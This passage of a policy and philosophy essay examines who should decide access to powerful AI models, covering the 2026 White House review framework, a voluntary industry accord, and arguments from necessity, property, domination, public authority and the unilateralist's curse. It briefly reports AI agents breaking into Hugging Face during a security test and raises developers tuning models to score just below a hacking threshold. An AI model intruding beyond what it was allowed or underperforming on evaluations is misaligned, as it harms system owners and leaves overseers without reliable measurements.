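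There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills to look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the June order classified the test for similar reasons but did not classify the framework. Telling a hospital how to apply for early access would not help an attacker. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as among the most sought-after in corporate America, although companies did not know how to get it.

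Smaller AI companies complained as well. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company can plan a launch around a possible 30-day review, while a start-up may not know that the review could apply to it.

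According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which people can use but not download. It does not clearly define which abilities count as state of the art or what makes a model a national security risk. It explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them. That is realistic, since developers cannot take back downloaded copies. For the same reason, a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one like Fable, which Anthropic could switch off within hours.

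The final version also gave companies no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. Axios considered this a significant gap after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with six technology companies. It has no legal force. On December 3, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the administration's AI task force to set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

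The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by that date to review whether the company is following the accord.

These measures respond mainly to models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. None of the dates announced in December concerns who may use a model. Outside auditors could still help with decisions about access, because the public has often had to rely on a company's own account of how dangerous its model is. But the companies will hire the auditors, which gives auditors who want to keep a client a reason to be lenient.

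### A public mandate and a public law

In April, Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic was run by an "ideological lunatic" who should not be the only one deciding what the military does, according to Axios. Apart from the insult, this is a serious objection to what both Anthropic and OpenAI were doing, because no voter or legislature had authorized either company to decide which hospitals, banks or foreign agencies could protect themselves with the best tools.

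Anthropic accepts much of this objection. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would restrict Anthropic too, which makes its support more credible. But the company would also benefit from predictable rules, and it could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could.

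The government had the public mandate that the companies lacked, but it mostly acted without clear public rules. The Pentagon's designations and the export directive drew on existing statutes, but the April objection and the request to OpenAI apparently did not. The review of new models rests on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

Supporters of the administration's approach can reply that Congress is slow, while a new model can appear every few months. If officials believe a model is dangerous, waiting for a new law may mean doing nothing while people misuse the model. Informal control can also work well. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee of physicists had no legal power, yet within weeks it controlled what American journals published on fission.

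But Breit relied on the agreement of the scientists and editors he was asking to stay silent. The voluntary review in the June order arguably rests on similar agreement, at least from the large companies that helped to shape it. However, Anthropic obeyed the June 12 directive under protest, and its customers had no say. An emergency might excuse acting without their agreement for a few days, but it doesn't excuse keeping the general rules secret after the emergency is over.

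Congress could give the government clear authority to license AI models, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1954. The Pentagon dispute suggests that the details of such a law would matter. Hegseth acted under a statute, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision even though he had announced it before completing the formal process. A licensing law would give companies little protection if it let officials act on any reasonable suspicion. It would need to specify which abilities require a license and how long a review can last, and oblige the agency to give written reasons. Companies would need a right of appeal to someone outside the agency, and so would users if the agency also decided who could have access.

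The bills the Congressional Research Service described in July were more modest. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing. Requiring tests restricts a company less than requiring permission, because a company that has tested a model can still release it unless the law lets an agency stop it. Testing would give the public better evidence of a model's dangers, but someone would still have to decide who could use a model that failed.

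## Arguments for and against a private right to decide

A company that restricts a dangerous technology usually argues that nobody else can act in time, or that it owns the technology. Critics reply that such power is objectionable however well the company uses it, and that choosing who faces a danger is a public matter. There is also a mathematical argument about how much one company's caution can achieve when several companies have the same technology.

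### Necessity

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits an argument from necessity:

1. Releasing the technology to everyone would do grave harm.
2. Restricting it prevents more harm than it causes.
3. No competent public body can act in time.
4. Therefore the company that holds the technology may restrict it for now.

One objection is that the company decides for itself whether there is an emergency, but somebody has to act first in any emergency. A tenant who smells gas may shut off her building's supply before an inspector arrives. She should then call the inspector, and she can't keep the gas off for a year based only on her own judgment. A company likewise needs to let outsiders test its claims soon after it acts.

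The third premise is also open to challenge, since in June the US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn almost overnight. But the premise is about competence, not speed, and a ban on foreign nationals was poorly suited to the stated danger. Still, a company whose own filters make mistakes cannot demand perfection from a public body, which should count as competent if it would do about as well as the company.

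Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify everything Anthropic did. Suppose 500 organizations could use a model safely, but the company can serve only 50 in the first month. The danger of a general release may justify keeping the model from the public, but the company needs another reason to serve a large security firm before a start-up.

The words "for now" matter too. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, allow a similar exception for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution that fails some of their tests may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. By that standard, a company that says it must decide because no public body exists has to help create one. It would lose this justification if it lobbied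 against such a body.

A restriction also becomes harder to justify over time. Once other people have similar tools, it prevents less harm but hinders harmless users as much as before. At some point the second premise becomes false, and the company doesn't control when. The company therefore has to keep checking what rival and freely downloadable models can do, and publish enough for others to judge whether the restriction is still justified.

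A temporary restriction on research can end once scientists agree how to proceed, even if some danger remains. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

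If a deadline arrived while the technology was still dangerous, the company could ask someone outside it for an extension, much as Parliament had to renew the Licensing Act of 1662 to keep it in force. Without the outsider's agreement, the restriction would lapse.

### Property and the Lockean proviso

A company might say that it needs no emergency, because the model is its own:

1. People who make something without wronging anyone may decide who uses it.
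2. The company made the model from materials that others can still use.
3. Withholding the model leaves nobody worse off than if the company had never made it.
4. Therefore the company may withhold it from anyone, for any reason.

This argument goes back to John Locke, who thought people could come to own a natural resource by working on it, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Locke's example was a man who drinks from a river and leaves a whole river for everyone else. *On water drinkers and magical springs* (Lambrecht, 2015) points out that the proviso, taken literally, would now forbid almost all ownership of natural resources, because whatever one person takes leaves less for others.

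Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, offered a weaker version of Locke's proviso. Under this version, taking an unowned thing does not create full ownership if it leaves people who can no longer use the thing worse off, unless the owner compensates them. Losing business to a competitor does not count as being made worse off in this sense.

Nozick argues that someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. The same applies to someone whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, even though the drought was not his fault. But Nozick holds that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, even if patients need it to survive.

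The owner of the last water hole and the researcher each control the whole supply of something others need. But people could have drunk the water if nobody had owned it, whereas the drug would not exist without the researcher. He has also left plenty of the chemicals for anyone else who wants to make it.

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) gives reasons to think an AI model is more like the water hole. Williams argues that models could not exist without the shared stock of human writing, and that most of their value comes from it. He cites a study finding that paying people to produce the training text would cost more than everything else that goes into a major model. AI companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, but he estimates that only a few billion is due to go to the people who produced the text, mostly from a $1.5 billion settlement over books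 that Anthropic used.

These figures are a good argument for paying authors, but they do not make a model comparable to the water hole. Nozick asks whether other people have lost the use of the materials, and they can still use the public text. In that respect a model is like a new drug, which may also owe most of its value to earlier research that its maker got for free.

However, the researcher presumably bought his chemicals, while AI companies took much of their text without asking. This matters because the first premise requires the maker to have wronged nobody. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, describes the usual defense that models store statistical patterns instead of copies and that human artists also learn from one another's work. He answers that people can hold a human artist responsible for how she uses another's work,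 but cannot hold a model responsible. He leaves open what property right would follow. Even if authors have such a right, it would not give anyone else access to Mythos.

AI may also make the shared stock of writing worse. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) warns that models may degrade the public resources they depend on, and *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, 2025) observes that developers tend to treat those resources as inexhaustible. If machine-written text makes reliable sources harder to find, later readers no longer have "as good" a supply, and developers might owe compensation. But most of this damage would come from models that millions of people use, so it is a poor reason to give more people access to a restricted one.

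Computing power may fit Nozick's water hole example better than text does, because using it leaves less for others. Leicht notes that serving each additional customer of an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and that Anthropic was so short of it that it sought a deal for a data center belonging to its rival xAI. Nozick thought that buying up all of a vital resource could violate the proviso even if each purchase was fair, though he expected rising prices to prevent this in practice. If a few companies bought nearly all the advanced chips, outsiders could no longer make their own model from easily available materials. For now, several companies are competing to buy the chips.

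Lambrecht, writing about copyright, raises a more basic objection to Nozick. Even if a work would not exist without its creator, it might still exist without exclusive rights. Some creators would have made the work anyway and just profit from excluding others. Lambrecht argues that to find out whether exclusive rights make people worse off, one should compare a world that has them with a world where everybody may reuse published works.

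But even in that second world, an author can refuse to give anyone a copy of her unpublished manuscript. A model that stays on a company's own computers is like that manuscript. Lambrecht's objection therefore leaves the company free to refuse access, but it counts against any right to stop others from building something similar. Nozick partly agrees. He thought people who independently invent something should be free to use it, and that patents should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within a year, so by Nozick's rule any exclusive right to what Mythos can do should last no more than a year.

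The property argument thus gives a company a good reason to refuse an ordinary sale, but its conclusion that the company may refuse for any reason is harder to accept. Suppose criminals have AI tools that ordinary defenses cannot stop, and only one company's model can find a hospital's weaknesses in time. Nozick would probably still compare the company to the researcher, since the hospital had no such protection before the model existed. His best reply to critics is that needing something does not entitle a person to someone else's work. That is persuasive when only one surgeon can perform an operation, because forcing him to operate would take over part of his life, but less so when a company could serve the hospital for the price of some computing.

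### Domination

Even a gatekeeper that decides well may have too much power. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases for years, but he is not free, because he depends on the master's continued goodwill.

Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument about employers in *Private Government* (2017). In her view, a workplace has a government because managers give orders and punish disobedience. That government is private because workers have no say in how managers use this power. She argues that workers' ability to quit does not change this, just as a ruler can still be a dictator when people are able to emigrate.

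Applied to gatekeepers, the argument runs:

1. Nobody should have the power to interfere at will in other people's important choices, even if he uses it kindly.
2. A company has that power when people depend on its technology and cannot hold it to account.
3. Therefore the company should give up the power or accept outside control over it.

A useful test case is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's armed forces relied on after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September they tried to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with sea drones, believing that Starlink coverage extended that far. When they found that it did not, they asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, to enable it, and he refused. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally reported that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast during the operation. Isaacson later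 corrected the passage, which Snopes (2023) quotes.

According to Fortune (2023), Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". It is still unclear whether the area ever had coverage. Musk said SpaceX had never activated it there, but the Washington Post said in a correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, that he had disabled it before the attack began.

The correction matters a great deal if freedom means that nobody interferes, because cutting off an army's communications during an attack is plainly interference, while turning down a request for more coverage may not be. The correction matters less on Pettit's account, because in both versions one businessman could decide where a country at war used its main means of communication. In Fox News' *'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike*, Isaacson said of his mistake, "I think it's the same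 point". All Ukraine could do was appeal to Musk, which gave its officials reason to flatter him. The Daily Wire quotes a Ukrainian minister's message to Musk that called him "the person who is changing the world through technology".

Musk nonetheless had a respectable reason to refuse, since a private citizen may decline to take part in a military attack. If SpaceX had been obliged to do whatever Ukraine asked, Ukraine would have had arbitrary power over it. A stronger objection is that the Ukrainians did not know where their coverage ended until they needed it. A contract could have specified where the service worked, what the army could use it for and who could change the terms. SpaceX could still have refused to support attacks, and Ukraine could have planned accordingly.

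A supplier has little power over customers who can easily go elsewhere, so this argument does not imply that every useful supplier dominates its customers, as a skeptic might object. A security researcher whom Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI, so competition gives her some protection. It protects her less if both companies use similar criteria, and it does not help non-customers who depend on software that somebody else has to protect.

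Giving the decision to a state does not necessarily solve the problem. Pettit thinks a state can hold power without dominating its citizens if they share control over it, through elections and a real chance to contest its decisions. In 2026 the White House kept its framework for AI models secret, so even Americans had little chance to contest it. Foreigners have no vote, though the state's decisions can affect them too, as when the export ban in June cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency.

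Leicht warns that a government could use access to AI as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as those over trade. He also suggests that an intelligence agency might want to delay wider access so that it could keep exploiting flaws that the model would help others fix. A company usually wants foreign customers, but a government may have reasons to turn them away. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't help a foreign applicant if the same government can overrule both. A state with public rules probably dominates its own citizens less than a company would, but it may dominate foreigners more.

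Leicht proposes that American allies bargain for access. They could offer cheap energy to American data centers in return for contracts that guarantee them use of the best models. A company that broke its promise could be left with an expensive data center and no electricity to run it. The companies and the allies would then depend on each other, but a country with no energy or money to spare would remain as dependent as before.

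### Public authority

A related argument concerns the kind of decision a gatekeeper makes:

1. When a company cannot protect everyone at once, its choice of whom to protect first determines who bears the risk.
2. People disagree about that choice because they have different values, and technical expertise cannot settle the disagreement.
3. Whoever makes such a choice needs authority from the people who bear the risk, or must at least answer to them.
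4. A company's staff usually have no such authority and do not answer to those people.
5. Therefore they should not make the choice alone.

Anthropic might try to serve "democratic resilience" by helping democracies protect their elections and essential services before attackers have similar tools. It would first have to decide which countries are democratic enough to qualify. In a country where two rivals claim to be the lawful government, it would have to choose between them or leave both undefended. It would also need a rule for allies that are becoming less democratic, which political scientists struggle to measure as it happens. Powerful autocracies might demand the same access as their smaller democratic neighbors and threaten the company if it refused.

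A simpler rule, such as giving the model first to people who will defend the common good, would raise the same problem. An American company might favor the firms that run software Americans use, while a citizen of a smaller country might think her own government's cybersecurity agency had a better claim. Anthropic's engineers may understand the software better than either country's government does, but that does not qualify them to decide whose claim comes first.

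Anthropic's actual criterion is how many people a successful attack would affect. Counting people is itself a political choice, though Anthropic could argue that it avoids politics. An attack that shut down every hospital in Iceland would be a national disaster, but it would directly affect only about 400,000 people, whereas Anthropic estimated 100 million for most of the partners it added in June. There may be good reasons to protect the largest systems first, but Icelanders could reasonably want a say in that decision.

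Critics can also ask too much of a company. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Anthropic is not obliged to protect a foreign ministry merely because it can. But the argument from public authority does not depend on such a duty, because a company's choice of whom to protect has political effects whether or not it had a duty to protect anyone.

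The argument also seems to demand a democratic mandate that no worldwide body has. Buchanan and Keohane faced the same difficulty with international institutions. They thought it unrealistic to require a global democracy, but considered the consent of governments insufficient, because many governments abuse their own citizens and even democracies tend to neglect foreigners. They proposed instead that an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, not persist in violating basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and follow its stated aims and procedures. Outsiders also need enough information to check whether it meets these standards and to challenge its goals.

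These standards were meant for bodies that make rules for states, and a company that turns down a customer claims much less authority. But in a later lecture, Keohane adapted them to situations that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. Cross-border access to the most capable AI models is arguably such a situation.

Anthropic's access program does fairly well on some of the standards. There is no public evidence that it violates basic human rights. Its partners have found thousands of serious flaws, though the benefit is hard to measure without knowing how many have been fixed. The government's handling of access was hardly a better alternative. The program also came closer to its stated aims once individual researchers could apply.

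The consent of democratic states is weaker. The US government has had a formal role in choosing early users since June, but no other democracy has a comparable one. Britain helped test the models but had no say in who could use them.

Accountability is the program's main weakness. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and people who can penalize the institution if it doesn't. Anthropic has published criteria, and the US government, investors and large customers can all penalize the company for its mistakes, but a refused applicant can only apply again. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar pattern at the World Bank, which answered more to its biggest donors than to the people its decisions affected. They conclude that an institution must be accountable to the right people, and that outsiders must be able to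 challenge the choice of those people.

They also suggest that outsiders may presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information they need to judge it. Similarly, a buyer can reasonably suspect that something is wrong with a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Anthropic has good reason to hide its files from criminals, but it could still show them to a trusted reviewer.

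### The unilateralist's curse

So far the arguments have treated the gatekeeper as the only holder of a technology. When several organizations hold it, any one of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues show that this makes a mistaken release more likely even if all of them mean well, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse:

1. Several holders can each release the technology, and one release is enough to make it available to everyone.
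2. Each holder may wrongly judge that a release would do more good than harm.
3. The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.
4. Therefore a holder should not rely on its own judgment alone.

When many people are each able to release something harmful, the caution of the others makes no difference once one person releases it. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two for hunting. The rabbits spread and became a major pest. Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret failed for the same reason when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results.

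In the mathematical version, each holder estimates the value of a release, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose a release would be harmful, and each holder has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that all *n* of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1, that chance is 10 percent with one holder, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten.

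One company's restraint matters most while few others have the technology, because it makes a difference only if all the others hold back too. By the same formula, if one of five holders promises never to release the technology, the chance of a release falls from 41 to 34 percent. With ten holders, it falls only from 65 to 61 percent.

These figures depend on the companies' errors being independent, which they probably are not, because AI companies use similar tests, hire from the same pool of experts and read one another's reports. Shared errors make a mistaken release less likely than the formula suggests, but they also make one company's restraint less useful. If all the companies made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 10 percent however many companies there were, but one company's promise would achieve nothing, because the others would release the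 technology whenever it would have. The model also leaves out commercial pressure, which could make every company more willing to release.

A similar calculation applies to refusals when several parties each have a veto. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Anthropic's top tier of access. Suppose either could block an applicant, and each wrongly refused 10 percent of legitimate ones. If their mistakes were independent, 19 percent of legitimate applicants would be refused. Adding a government reviewer therefore makes access safer but increases wrongful refusals, unless the two reviewers discuss their disagreements or someone can overrule them.

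Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which makes holders less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, vote, or defer to an existing institution. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a larger apparent benefit before it acts. In one version of the model, a holder should act only if the apparent benefit is at least half the typical size of an error when there are two holders, and about equal to it when there are four.

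A vote among only the companies that hold a technology leaves out everyone who could have developed it but chose not to because it seemed too dangerous. It also leaves out the people who would suffer from a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems but do not resolve them. The argument from public authority gives a reason to include at least the people who would suffer.

The principle could also silence people who are right when most of their colleagues are wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, a point that an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes. But they also argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures,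 and that earlier societies deferred so much to authority that some independence was a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so the correction may no longer be needed.

Ellsberg's case is also a poor guide to releasing an AI model that is good at hacking. He gave the public information about its own government, and the public might well have supported him if asked. A company that let everyone download such a model would expose people in every country to attack, and it could not take the copies back.

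Laws can stop companies from acting alone, but a national law binds only the companies in that country. If each country decides for itself, the country that considers a release least dangerous is the most likely to allow it. American rules that bound both Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop a developer in another country from publishing an equivalent model for anyone to download.
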